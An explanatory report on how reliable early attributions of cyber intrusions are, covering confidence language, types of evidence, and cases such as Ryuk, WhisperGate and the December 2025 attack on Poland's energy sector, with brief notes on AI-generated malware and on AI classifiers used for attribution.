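# How reliable early attributions of cyber intrusions are, and what this means for AI developers

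## What an attribution claims, and who makes it

In computer security, an attribution is a judgement about who is responsible for an intrusion, meaning an unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. Governments rely on attributions when they impose sanctions or bring charges, and companies rely on them when they decide what to protect. An early attribution is one made while the investigation is still open, usually in the first days or weeks. Some early attributions later change. This matters to companies that train frontier AI models (AI developers, also called AI labs) because intruders target them and because they publish attributions themselves.

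### The machine, the person and the responsible party

Suppose a Danish maker of wind-turbine blades finds that someone copied its design files over the weekend. The firm's logs record the files going to a rented server in Rotterdam. Anton, a freelancer living in a third country, operates the server. A broker paid him for the files. The broker's only client is a state-owned engineering group whose chairman used to work for his country's intelligence service. So far the firm knows only the server's address.

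*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 Hoover Institution essay by Herbert Lin, distinguishes between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. All three attributions can be true of the same intrusion. Finding the machine is mostly technical work, and the trail may stop at a server whose provider kept no records. Technical traces alone cannot establish who was at the keyboard, since someone else may have been using a suspect's login. Investigators also need evidence that ties the suspect to the act, such as a payment or a boastful forum post.

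Identifying the responsible party is only partly a matter of fact. Someone who had read every message between Anton, the broker and the chairman would still have to decide how much involvement makes a state responsible. Lin uses a scale from the security scholar Jason Healey, on which a state may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or carry it out with its own staff. Lin found no international agreement on how far up that scale a state must be before others may hold it responsible.

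Which answer matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. The Danish firm's network staff want to block the Rotterdam server and can do so without knowing about Anton. A prosecutor needs to identify Anton, and a government that wants to prevent a repeat has to reach whoever would otherwise hire the next freelancer. A headline about "an attack from the Netherlands" would be true only of the server, not of anyone involved. Official vocabulary is also ambiguous. The glossary in *Cyber Threats to Elections*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of an operation, so an American official who uses the word may mean Anton, the people who paid him, or both.

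### Why certainty does not carry upwards

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) presents the Q Model, the best-known account of how investigators trace an intrusion to its sponsor. The model is based partly on interviews with people who do this work, and it sorts their questions into three levels. Tactical questions cover how the intruder got in, with what tools, and where the data went. Operational questions cover what the attacker was after and whether the incident belongs to a larger campaign. Analysts answer these by combining the technical findings with other information and testing competing explanations. Strategic questions cover who was responsible and why. The tail of the Q is communicating the result, which Rid and Buchanan count as part of the work because publication can bring in new evidence and can also make the attacker change course. They did not intend the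 model as a checklist, since an investigation can start at the strategic level, for instance with a tip from a spy before any security system has detected the intrusion.

In the Danish case, the tactical answer, that the intruder used a supplier's stolen password, might be close to certain. The operational answer, that the blade designs were probably the target, is a fair inference because the intruder went straight to them and ignored the payroll. The same evidence barely helps answer the strategic question, because half a dozen manufacturers would like those files and code seldom reveals a motive. Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty tends to grow as the analysis moves from technical to political questions, and that more forensic detail does not by itself reduce it.

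Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investigators are 95% sure that Anton ran the server. If he did, they are 80% sure that he was working for the broker, and if that is also right, 70% sure that the broker was acting for the engineering group. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. A press release that named the engineering group on this basis would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the investigators were at least 70% sure of each step.

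Investigators can sometimes find evidence about the top of the chain directly, without working up through each step. In 1998, intruders were found in the networks of the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a case later known as Moonlight Maze. The digital traces at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military investigators then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked for signs that communications equipment had recently been installed. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence made it possible to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An investigator can also be surer of an organisation than of the individuals in it, much as a radar operator can recognise an air force without knowing who the pilots are.

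An attribution usually combines several claims, any of which can be wrong while the others are right. ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) describes attribution as "a series of judgments" about whether the incident was isolated, who the likely perpetrator was, what the motive may have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led the operation.

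### Clusters and culprits

Investigators can often say that two intrusions look like the work of the same people long before they can name anyone. Analysts group intrusions that share tools, infrastructure or methods into a threat cluster, whether or not anyone knows who is behind them. ODNI's glossary uses the term "intrusion set" for much the same thing. Security firms give their clusters code names, many of them beginning with APT, for "advanced persistent threat".

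If the Danish theft resembles four earlier ones, an analyst can correctly group all five under one label without knowing that Anton exists. Naming a culprit is a separate step, and either step can go wrong independently. An analyst may put an intrusion in the wrong cluster, or may put it in the right cluster when somebody gave that cluster the wrong name years ago, so that every intrusion added to it is blamed on the wrong culprit. The boundaries of a cluster also depend partly on who draws them. Rid and Buchanan found that companies and agencies use different methods, so the same campaign may be larger or smaller in one firm's files than in another's.

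The American security firm Mandiant took both steps in its 2013 report on a cluster it called APT1. It first attributed a large number of intrusions between 2006 and 2013 to a single organisation. It then argued that the organisation was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, because the two matched in mission, resources and location in Shanghai. Mandiant stated high confidence in this link but conceded one alternative, that a secret and well-funded group of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. It was far less certain of the real names of individual operators, as Lin recounts. A reader could accept that a single organisation was responsible and still doubt that it was Unit 61398, although Mandiant's alternative makes that doubt hard to sustain.

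### Who speaks, and what they gain

The victim holds the logs and the affected machines, so it has the most direct evidence, but its view is the narrowest because it usually has no data from anyone else's systems. It may stay silent to avoid awkward questions from customers, and Rid and Buchanan note that an organisation that sees no obvious damage may not investigate at all. But once the loss is public, a company looks less careless if the thief was a foreign intelligence service than if it was a teenager, which is a reason to treat a victim's first account with some caution.

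Security firms work for many victims, so they can see clusters. But Lin warns that their attribution reports are marketing, that a firm gains by publishing before its competitors, and that the hurry may lower the quality of the analysis. No outside body checks the work before it appears. Rivals can examine a report once it is published, though, and the firm has a reputation to lose. In 2014 Rid and Buchanan judged that the most detailed and useful public attributions came from companies, not governments. Lin also warns that officials may quietly suggest to former colleagues in the private sector where to look. If the firm and the government then agree, their conclusions are not independent.

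Governments can draw on the most evidence, since they can add intercepted messages and informants to the forensic traces, but they can disclose the least of it. The standard reason, given by ODNI, is that publishing the full basis for a judgement would expose the sources and methods behind it. Going public is also a political decision. ORF America (2023) observes that states often choose not to attribute an operation publicly even when they could pursue attribution, and Lin notes that a private report can suit officials very well, because they can cite its conclusion without taking responsibility for it. Officials' expectations can influence their conclusions too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without supporting evidence, that Iran ordered it.

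Large online platforms are an odd case because they may well have good evidence for an attribution but give the user none. Google and Facebook have warned individual users that a state may be trying to get into their accounts, but have declined to explain how they know, saying that an explanation would help the attackers.

Journalists seldom have the evidence themselves and depend mostly on what the others will tell them. They can still report an attribution that no source explicitly made. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, gave a speech describing Shamoon, a destructive program that had struck the Saudi oil company Aramco. A few paragraphs later he said that Iran was working to use cyberspace to its advantage, but he did not explicitly link the two. The international press widely reported the speech as an accusation against Iran.

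Anyone still watching an intruder has another reason to stay silent, because intruders read the reports. When the Russian security firm Kaspersky published its findings on an espionage operation called Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. The group in Mandiant's APT1 report stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level of activity until nearly 160 days after publication. That may be a success for a defender, but an investigator who had hoped to learn more loses a chance to do so.

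### Probability words and confidence levels

US intelligence analysts use two separate scales to express doubt, and people often confuse them in public discussion. One scale measures likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who state a probability in words to choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a percentage range.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
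| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is therefore weaker than many readers assume. An analyst who writes that the engineering group likely commissioned the theft may think there is a 45% chance that it did not.

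The other scale, the confidence level (low, moderate or high), describes how well the evidence supports the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen five thousand heads can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has only glimpsed the coin might give the same probability with low confidence, and should expect to change it sooner. For this reason, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In the Danish case, a properly written judgement would read, "The engineering group probably commissioned the theft. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one informant."

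The standards neither define "high confidence" nor attach a percentage to it. Lin quotes the usual definitions, which come from guidelines that accompanied a US intelligence estimate on Iran. High confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the question permits a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means that it is questionable or fragmentary. Security firms have adapted this scale. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, for example, adds conditions suited to intrusions, including that analysts have found little potential for deception and have considered alternatives. The Sophos document and the US guidelines both include a warning that a high-confidence judgement can be wrong.

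The intelligence agencies themselves are not happy with the scale. The National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, reviewed how they use it in a paper based on information up to April 2019, which ODNI released in 2024. It found that most agencies agreed on the three words but disagreed on the criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first; some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Agencies also appeared to default to "moderate" for most products. In the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all agreed that the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances, but the CIA and FBI held that judgement with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. It is unclear from the published text whether the NSA trusted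 the evidence less or applied a stricter test.

Outside the intelligence agencies, attributions rarely include even a confidence level. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states naming attackers gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. How much confidence an attribution needs depends on how it will be used. Lin argues that a government needs more confidence before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest, and more before accusing a powerful country than a weak one.

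### What time adds, and how attributions change

After a day, the Danish firm would typically know that files had left its network and what address they went to, and it might have one sample of the intruder's software. Anyone who names a culprit then is relying heavily on guesses about who had a motive. After a month, investigators may have worked out how the intruder got in, compared the incident with others and placed it in a cluster, and the company that rented out the server may have answered a legal request for its records. By two years there may be an indictment, an informant or a rival firm's analysis, or there may be nothing further because the damage was modest and nobody paid for more work. In the case of Unit 61398, the US Justice Department charged five officers in May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report.

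This is a rough order, not a timetable. As Lin writes, "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution." Given months and access to many kinds of source, investigators can often make progress. Early judgements draw on less information, so they deserve less confidence, though a particular one may turn out to be right.

A revision is a change to an attribution based on later evidence, and it can take several forms. A reversal replaces one culprit with another, as when the Danish firm blames a competitor in its own country and then finds that the broker was responsible. A refinement corrects details but keeps the same culprit. For example, researchers found the main version of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, in July 2010. They later learned that earlier versions dated back to at least November 2005 and spread by a different method. This changed the known history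 of the operation but did not point to a different author. In a withdrawal, whoever made the attribution retracts it without naming another culprit.

Withdrawn attributions are easy to miss. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from what they published before, but the rule does not apply to security firms or newspapers, which can stop repeating a claim without explanation.

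Some attributions are neither revised nor generally accepted. In December 2014 the US government blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures. Critics outside government called the public evidence weak and suspected a disgruntled insider, while officials had evidence they would not publish. Unresolved disputes like this produce no correction, so anyone who measures error by counting revisions will count the original attribution as correct, whichever side was right.

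## The evidence investigators use, and how it is weighed

Investigators work from roughly six kinds of evidence: the addresses and servers an attacker used, the code of the malicious software, the attacker's habits, traces of language and working hours, the choice of victim, and intelligence from informants or intercepted messages. These differ in what they can show, how easily someone else could leave the same trace, and how soon investigators obtain them. Much of the earliest evidence is easy for attackers to fake or share.

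### Addresses and servers

Investigators can usually get an internet address within hours, because the victim's logs record where a connection came from. The address identifies a machine, often only the last in a chain that the attacker rented or broke into. When intruders attacked a Polish energy company in December 2025, they tried to route traffic through a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET, a Slovak security firm, concluded that somebody had probably hijacked the server.

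IP addresses are more useful as evidence when they recur. Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence (the GRU), reused addresses and domain names in several attacks, including one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015, which helped investigators tie the attacks together, as Adamov and Carlsson recount in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025). But addresses quickly pass from one user to another. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence arm of the American security firm Palo Alto Networks, considers them unreliable for long-term tracking and looks for relationships between servers, such as the same odd configuration or the same pattern in how someone registered the domains. Finding these relationships can take days or weeks, since analysts have to collect records from outside the victim's network. Copying the way a known group builds a whole network is more work than renting a server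 from the hosting company it prefers, which anybody can do.

Officials can also misread an address. On 20 March 2013, data-deleting software disabled an estimated 30,000 computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The next day, the Korea Communications Commission, a state regulator, announced that the attack had come from an address in China, PBS (2013) reported. The commission did not accuse anyone, and one of its directors said that it was "keeping all kinds of possibilities open", according to SecurityWeek. But the Chinese address increased suspicion of North Korea, as Lim (2013) noted that day. Earlier attacks that South Koreans blamed on the North had also been traced to China, and local analysts believed that North Korean hackers had trained there and still worked from there.

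On 22 March the commission withdrew the claim. The address belonged to a computer inside Nonghyup Bank, one of the victims. A company can assign addresses on its private network largely as it chooses, and the one the bank had used happened to match a public address in China. "We were careless in our efforts to double-check and triple-check," an official told reporters, according to Dark Reading's *South Korea Changes Story On Bank Hacks*. The official promised that the commission would make announcements only when its evidence was certain.

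Within a day, the correction overturned the finding about the machine, but it hardly affected the view of who was responsible. *Nonghyup Attack Traced to IP Address in S.Korea*, a news item by l33tdawg (2013), reports that the joint civilian, government and military team still believed North Korean hackers had struck through a third country. The team may have had better reasons for that belief than the Chinese address. But anyone outside the team who had suspected North Korea partly because of that address should have become a little less sure.

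### Code

An analyst with a copy of the malware can often compare it with older samples within a day or two. Close similarities suggest that the same programmers wrote both, or that the later programmer had the earlier source code. Adamov and Carlsson give the example of Agent.BTZ, which attackers used against the US Defense Department in 2008. Much of its code reappeared in Snake, a tool of the Russian group Turla.

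Programmers sell, leak and steal code, though, and some of the most popular intrusion tools are available to anyone. Robert M. Lee, a co-founder of the American industrial-security firm Dragos, also points out that analysts who call a piece of code unique to one group know only that it is unique among the intrusions they have seen. No firm sees every intrusion, and Lee thinks analysts usually overestimate how much they see.

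A newer problem is that a language model may have written the code. In the December 2025 attacks in Poland, attackers hit a manufacturer with a file-destroying script that the state response team CERT Polska named LazyWiper. One function contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would probably not have written, and used a method that was apparently meant to save time but slowed the program. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* concludes that a large language model probably generated most of the script, and that the script was useless for attribution because it had no distinctive features. If attackers generate more of their code this way, comparing programming styles will help investigators less often.

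### Habits, language and hours

Tradecraft takes longer to establish, because investigators have to reconstruct what the intruder did and then find earlier intrusions to compare it with. A broad description such as "steals passwords" is nearly useless because it fits almost every attacker. Unit 42 looks at the exact commands, tools and settings, and at slips such as a typo in a command or a programmer's nickname in a file. Tradecraft is hard to fake, because an impostor would have to keep up another group's habits for the whole operation. It spreads much more easily between groups that aren't trying to deceive anyone, since colleagues teach one another and anyone can read the published reports on how a group works.

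In January 2022 a data-destroying attack called WhisperGate hit Ukrainian government bodies. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, saw a resemblance to earlier work by Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. ESET attributed a series of such attacks, including WhisperGate, to Sandworm with varying degrees of confidence. Adamov and Carlsson also blamed Sandworm, based on the tactics and techniques used. In September 2024, however, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against members of a different GRU unit, 29155, previously better known for assassination and sabotage.

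Adamov and Carlsson then tested whether software could have told the two units apart. They gave eight standard machine-learning classifiers the traces and techniques from WhisperGate, with ten groups to choose from. Five ranked Sandworm first, and three ranked first Ember Bear, an industry name for the hackers of Unit 29155. The scores didn't help show which was right, because a neural network gave Sandworm 92% and another classifier gave Ember Bear 92%. ChatGPT put Sandworm first at 80% and gave four other groups between 55% and 70% each, so its five probabilities added up to 330%. It did better when Adamov and Carlsson gave it additional intelligence, but that would have helped in January 2022 only to the extent that the intelligence existed then.

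Language and working hours can suggest where an attacker lives. In its report on Unit 61398, Mandiant drew on Chinese-language traces in the code and on a pattern of activity that fitted the routines of the Chinese military. A foreign word in a file name may turn up on the first day, but a working pattern takes weeks of activity to establish. It also fits everyone who keeps the same hours, and Moscow is in the same time zone as Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi. Attackers can easily fake both kinds of evidence. The WhisperGate attackers, for example, tried to pass as Polish hackers in messages on Ukrainian government websites.

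### Victims and informants

Investigators know from the start who the victim is, which narrows the list of suspects when few parties could want the result, as with Stuxnet. More often, too many parties would want it, as in the Danish case. Using a decoy victim takes a fair amount of effort, since the attacker has to break into it, but Unit 42 still checks whether the victims look chosen to incriminate someone else. A motive alone is hardly evidence, because investigators can easily think of one for whomever they already suspect.

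Informants, intercepted messages and seized records can lead directly to a person or an office. They are also harder to fake, although an informant can lie. But they are mostly available only to governments, and usually well after the event, as DomainTools, a firm that sells data about internet domains, notes. (A company whose AI model the attacker used may have something comparable in its records of prompts and payments.)

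The WhisperGate indictment came almost 32 months after the attack and may still have been wrong about one defendant, a 22-year-old Russian civilian. In 2025 the investigative outlet The Insider, which had obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server, reported that the man's father had been responsible for carrying out the campaigns.

DomainTools adds that this kind of evidence covers only the intrusion it concerns. An indictment may establish who carried out one attack, but analysts who blame the same people for the next one must again rely on similarities in code, servers and habits, and the connection weakens over time.

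### Competing hypotheses and the Ryuk case

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for avoiding the mistake of starting with a suspect and collecting whatever evidence fits. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and compares every piece of evidence with each of them, looking especially for evidence that would be hard to explain if a given hypothesis were true. McAfee's *Ryuk Ransomware Attack*, published in January 2019, says that the strongest hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. A finding that fits every hypothesis equally well should not count.

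McAfee, an American security firm, was trying to correct a mistake about Ryuk, a program that appeared in August 2018 and encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand a ransom. In *Ryuk Ransomware*, Cohen and Herzog (2018) compared Ryuk with an older program called Hermes and found that the encryption routines had much the same structure. Ryuk's author had not replaced the marker "HERMES" that the program writes into encrypted files. Ryuk also skipped folders belonging to AhnLab, a South Korean antivirus product, although the attacks were not aimed at South Koreans.

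In October 2017, thieves stole $60 million from a Taiwanese bank and set off the Hermes ransomware on its network as a diversion. The bank later recovered the money. Researchers commonly attributed the theft to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Cohen and Herzog, who worked for the security firm Check Point, left open whether the operators of Hermes were also behind Ryuk or someone else had obtained the Hermes source code.

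Some later accounts dropped the second explanation. On 29 December 2018 an attack delayed the printing of several major American newspapers, and an anonymous insider said the program was Ryuk. Some media reports then blamed North Korea. According to TechTarget, so did Data Resolution, a cloud company that had suffered its own Ryuk attack. Within days, Lee objected that an attribution cannot simply be passed along a chain, here from Ryuk to Hermes, Hermes to Lazarus, and Lazarus to North Korea. Even the last link was imprecise, because many analysts had come to use "Lazarus" for almost anything North Korean.

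In January 2019 CrowdStrike, McAfee and FireEye separately concluded that Russian-speaking criminals were the more likely culprits (SiliconANGLE, 2019). McAfee had found a forum post from August 2017, two months before the Taiwanese theft, in which a Russian speaker offered Hermes for sale. CrowdStrike gave the price as $300. McAfee's head of investigations admitted in Dark Reading's *Ryuk Ransomware Attribution May Be Premature* that the firm had investigated the theft at the time but had not looked closely at the ransomware.

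The table applies the method to the main findings.

| Finding | If a North Korean group ran Ryuk | If Russian-speaking criminals ran Ryuk |
|---|---|---|
| Ryuk reuses Hermes code | Expected, because Lazarus had used Hermes | Expected, because Hermes was for sale |
| Ryuk skips AhnLab folders | A leftover from Hermes | A leftover from Hermes |
| Victims had paid about $3.7 million | Expected, because North Korean groups steal for money | Expected |
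| TrickBot, a tool of a Russia-based criminal group, was on victims' networks | Needs a deal with that group | Expected |
| A file on a victim's network had a Russian name | Needs a plant or a Russian-speaking helper | Expected |
| Someone in Moscow uploaded a new Ryuk script to a file-scanning website | Needs a helper or a victim in Russia | Expected, if the criminals were testing it |

The shared code fits both columns, so it doesn't favor either. The evidence against the North Korean hypothesis is in the last three rows, and none of it is conclusive. CrowdStrike considered whether a Russian victim might have uploaded the script, but thought this less likely because the attackers had only just moved those commands out of the main program.

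CrowdStrike also noted that Hermes refused to run on computers set to Russian, Ukrainian or Belarusian, a common precaution among criminals in Russia who want to avoid trouble with the local police. This is good evidence about who wrote Hermes but weaker evidence about who ran Ryuk, because Ryuk's developers had removed the check.

CrowdStrike had medium-high confidence that Ryuk's operators worked from Russia. McAfee called a criminal operation the most likely explanation but said it did not know who was responsible. In June 2019, CrowdStrike revised its attribution slightly. It had treated the operators as a distinct sub-group of the TrickBot gang, but now decided, with high confidence, that the core gang ran Ryuk itself.

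The method can rank only the explanations that somebody thought to list, and it doesn't give the probability of any of them. It also treats planted clues the same as real ones, so a clue planted to implicate someone else makes the true culprit look less likely to be responsible.

### A worked calculation

To arrive at a probability, an analyst has to estimate how far each finding should shift the odds. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one suspect carried out the intrusion, divided by its probability if someone else did.

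Take the Danish wind-turbine firm again. All the numbers here are invented. Investigators start by giving a 30% chance to actor X, a group that has stolen turbine designs before. The odds are therefore 30 to 70, or 0.43 to 1. They then find code that overlaps with X's. Such an overlap turns up in 80% of X's intrusions and in 20% of similar intrusions by others, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The intruder also kept X's usual working hours, which is twice as probable if X did it. If the two findings are independent, the investigators can multiply:

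0.43 × 4 × 2 = 3.43

Odds of 3.43 to 1 are a probability of 3.43 ÷ 4.43, or 77%.

But the findings may not be independent. Perhaps the only other people who have that code are former colleagues of X who live in the same city. They would keep the same hours as X, so the working hours add no evidence once investigators have accounted for the code. The odds are then 0.43 × 4, or 1.71 to 1, which is a probability of 63%.

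If other groups imitate X's code, some to save effort and some so that X gets the blame, the overlap might turn up in 50% of intrusions by others instead of 20%. Its likelihood ratio would then fall from 4 to 1.6. If the hours still add nothing, the probability that X committed this theft would be 41%, which is below one half, although the investigators have found exactly the same evidence.

The result also depends on the initial probability. If it were 10% instead of 30%, the two independent findings would raise it to only 47%. The investigators must also avoid counting evidence twice. They chose 30% partly because X steals turbine designs, so they cannot count the choice of victim again.

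In real cases, nobody knows these ratios very precisely. Estimating how often other groups' code overlaps with X's would require a representative sample of those groups' intrusions, and Lee's point about what analysts see applies here too. The calculation is still a useful check because it makes the analyst consider how often the same evidence would appear if someone else were responsible, which people who blamed North Korea for Ryuk because of the shared code had not done.

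### Unit 42's scheme

According to Unit 42, attribution has often depended on a few researchers' judgement. In 2025 it published a scheme meant to make its attributions more consistent. Its analysts use a scale called the Admiralty System to give each piece of evidence a letter from A to F for how reliable the source is and a number from 1 to 6 for how credible the information is. Data from Unit 42's own monitoring starts with an A, which an analyst can lower if the attacker may have interfered with the logs. A plausible but unconfirmed report from a source with a mostly good record might get a B2.

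The scheme has three levels. Analysts can usually form an activity cluster once they have at least two related events and can explain in writing why the events belong together. If they become confident that a single actor is behind the activity, they can promote the cluster to a temporary threat group, normally after at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. A sudden change in methods or targets is a reason to wait, because two actors may be involved. Analysts can move faster if a major incident produces an unusual amount of good data.

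Under these rules, an intrusion by an unknown group would rarely get beyond the first level in its first weeks. Analysts can still match a new intrusion to a group that already has a name, so the waiting period does not prevent a hasty match. The grades are not probabilities of guilt, and analysts may adjust them, although *From clusters to actors*, by Wilhoit and Falcone, describes the scoring as quantifiable.

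A scheme like this also cannot control what the company decides to publish. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks reported that a group it called TGR-STA-1030 had broken into government and infrastructure networks in 37 countries. It said with high confidence that the group was state-backed and operated out of Asia, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberspy Group Hacked Governments and Critical Infrastructure in 37 Countries*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (in Insurance Journal, 2026) that a draft had connected the group to Beijing, and that the company had toned down the finding because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients. China had reportedly just banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security firms, including Palo Alto. A reader who sees only a vague attribution cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the publisher was afraid of the consequences.

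### The attack on Poland's power grid

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at about 30 Polish renewable-energy sites and a large heat and power plant. Security firms and the Polish response team disagreed about which Russian intelligence service was responsible.

ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence on 23 January. Dragos, which was helping respond to part of the attack, reached a similar conclusion in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. It attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a cluster that overlaps with Sandworm.

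On 30 January CERT Polska published a different attribution, based mainly on the attackers' infrastructure. The attackers had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers. Using commercial data on network traffic, CERT Polska found more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. The way these devices communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for a cluster called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI had connected that cluster to Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB) in August 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*.

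ESET and CERT Polska agreed on many of the technical facts. Both found that the script that spread the destructive program through the heat and power plant's network worked much like Sandworm's scripts but shared little or no code with them. ESET counted the technique as evidence for Sandworm, while CERT Polska thought the resemblance was too general. ESET also saw similarities between the destructive program and one it had attributed to Sandworm after an attack on a Ukrainian financial institution. Both programs skipped certain folders and treated large and small files differently. CERT Polska made its own comparison with programs linked to Sandworm and found too little similarity for an attribution.

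ESET's other reasons were that Sandworm often attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones before, and that ESET knew of no other recently active group that had used such destructive programs against targets in the European Union. The last argument is weak when a group does something for the first time. According to CERT Polska, this was the first publicly described destructive operation by Static Tundra, so a search limited to groups with a record of destruction would have missed it. ESET acknowledged, as evidence against its own view, that Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland had been covert or disguised as ransomware.

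Both groups may have taken part. ESET limited its attribution to the destruction of data because it had not seen how the attackers got in, and it suggested that another group might have broken in first. In 2025 it had seen the group UAC-0099 break into Ukrainian targets and then pass the access to Sandworm. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes such sharing of access as a growing complication for attribution.

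A simple handover from Static Tundra to Sandworm is less likely in the Polish case because CERT Polska found the overlap with Static Tundra both in the break-in and in the connections the attackers used to deploy the destructive software. Sandworm would have had to take over Static Tundra's servers as well as its access. CERT Polska did not rule this out and said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

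On 13 July 2026 the UK and EU member states attributed the attack to the FSB's Centre 16. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* gives no evidence for the attribution. The governments may have had intercepts or informants, or they may have relied mainly on the infrastructure that CERT Polska had already described. In the second case, their statement adds authority but little new evidence. The statement makes the FSB the best-supported suspect, though it does not rule out a smaller role for Sandworm. The early attributions by ESET and Dragos were therefore right about the country but probably wrong, or at least incomplete, about the intelligence service.

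Some of the evidence took even longer to emerge. On the same morning in December, a smaller heat and power plant, which supplied about 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and its water treatment system. Maintenance work was under way, so the operator assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. The analysis took more than three months, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026.

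The attackers had entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network to reach the plant. They then wrecked the controller they had come in through and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. To get the turbine running again, the plant's staff restored other controllers to factory settings, unintentionally erasing the logs. Investigators could recover the login records from the wind farm's router because its old software happened to keep them through a factory reset.

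## State operations that first looked like crime or activism

The operator of the smaller Polish heat plant mistook sabotage for an engineer's error, although the attackers had done nothing to mislead it. In other cases, a state's hackers have deliberately disguised their attack as crime or activism by leaving a ransom note or claiming the attack in the name of a political group. This is a form of false flag, in which an attacker plants evidence or adopts an identity so that someone else gets the blame.

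### Why a state would pass for a criminal

A disguise can work even if it is temporary. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, who thinks attackers need only plant "seeds of doubt" to keep democratic governments from reacting. The accused government can then deny everything, and allies that would rather avoid a quarrel have a reason to wait. If proof arrives eight months later, the factories are running again and public attention has moved on.

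An attack that looks criminal also tends to draw a weaker response, because it goes to the police. In September 2025, after hackers had stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, Gareth Mott of the British defence think tank RUSI told The Record that the state would presumably have taken charge if armed attackers had seized the company's Solihull plant. In a computer breach that falls short of catastrophe, officials tend to act as observers.

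The victim's government may also find the disguise convenient. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that policymakers in many countries avoid attributing attacks because they would then have to decide how to respond. Leiserson (2026) criticises Britain in particular for this in *What's in a Norm?*.

But criminal methods also have practical advantages. Kaiser, who now works for Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, points out that they are fast and easy to repeat, and that they exploit weaknesses found almost everywhere. A state may therefore use them because they work, and look like a criminal by accident. It may also employ real criminals. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, with the FBI and the Australian police, reported that Russian intelligence services had used the Moscow ransomware gang Evil Corp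 for attacks and espionage against NATO members. An investigator who correctly identifies the criminals in such a case still hasn't identified the state that employed them.

The simplest way to make a state operation look like crime is to leave a ransom note, which takes a few minutes to write and includes a sum, a bitcoin address and a way to make contact. An invented group needs a name, a logo and a social-media account. A leak site, where extortionists publish stolen files to pressure victims, takes more work to maintain because a site with only one victim looks suspicious. Attackers can also use the name of an existing group to take advantage of its reputation.

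### TV5Monde, 2015

On the evening of 8 April 2015, the French international broadcaster TV5Monde lost all its channels. Messages supporting Islamic State, signed by a group called CyberCaliphate, appeared on its website and Facebook page. Gunmen had killed twelve people at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe. The interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, said the next day that many signs pointed to a terrorist act, and prosecutors in Paris opened a terrorism investigation.

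The attack took much more skill than the group had shown before. In January, hackers using the same name had taken over the Twitter account of US Central Command, which took little more than a password. Taking a broadcaster off the air required an understanding of its transmission equipment. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, later found that the intruders had first entered the network on 23 January and explored it for weeks before they wiped the software from its switches and routers.

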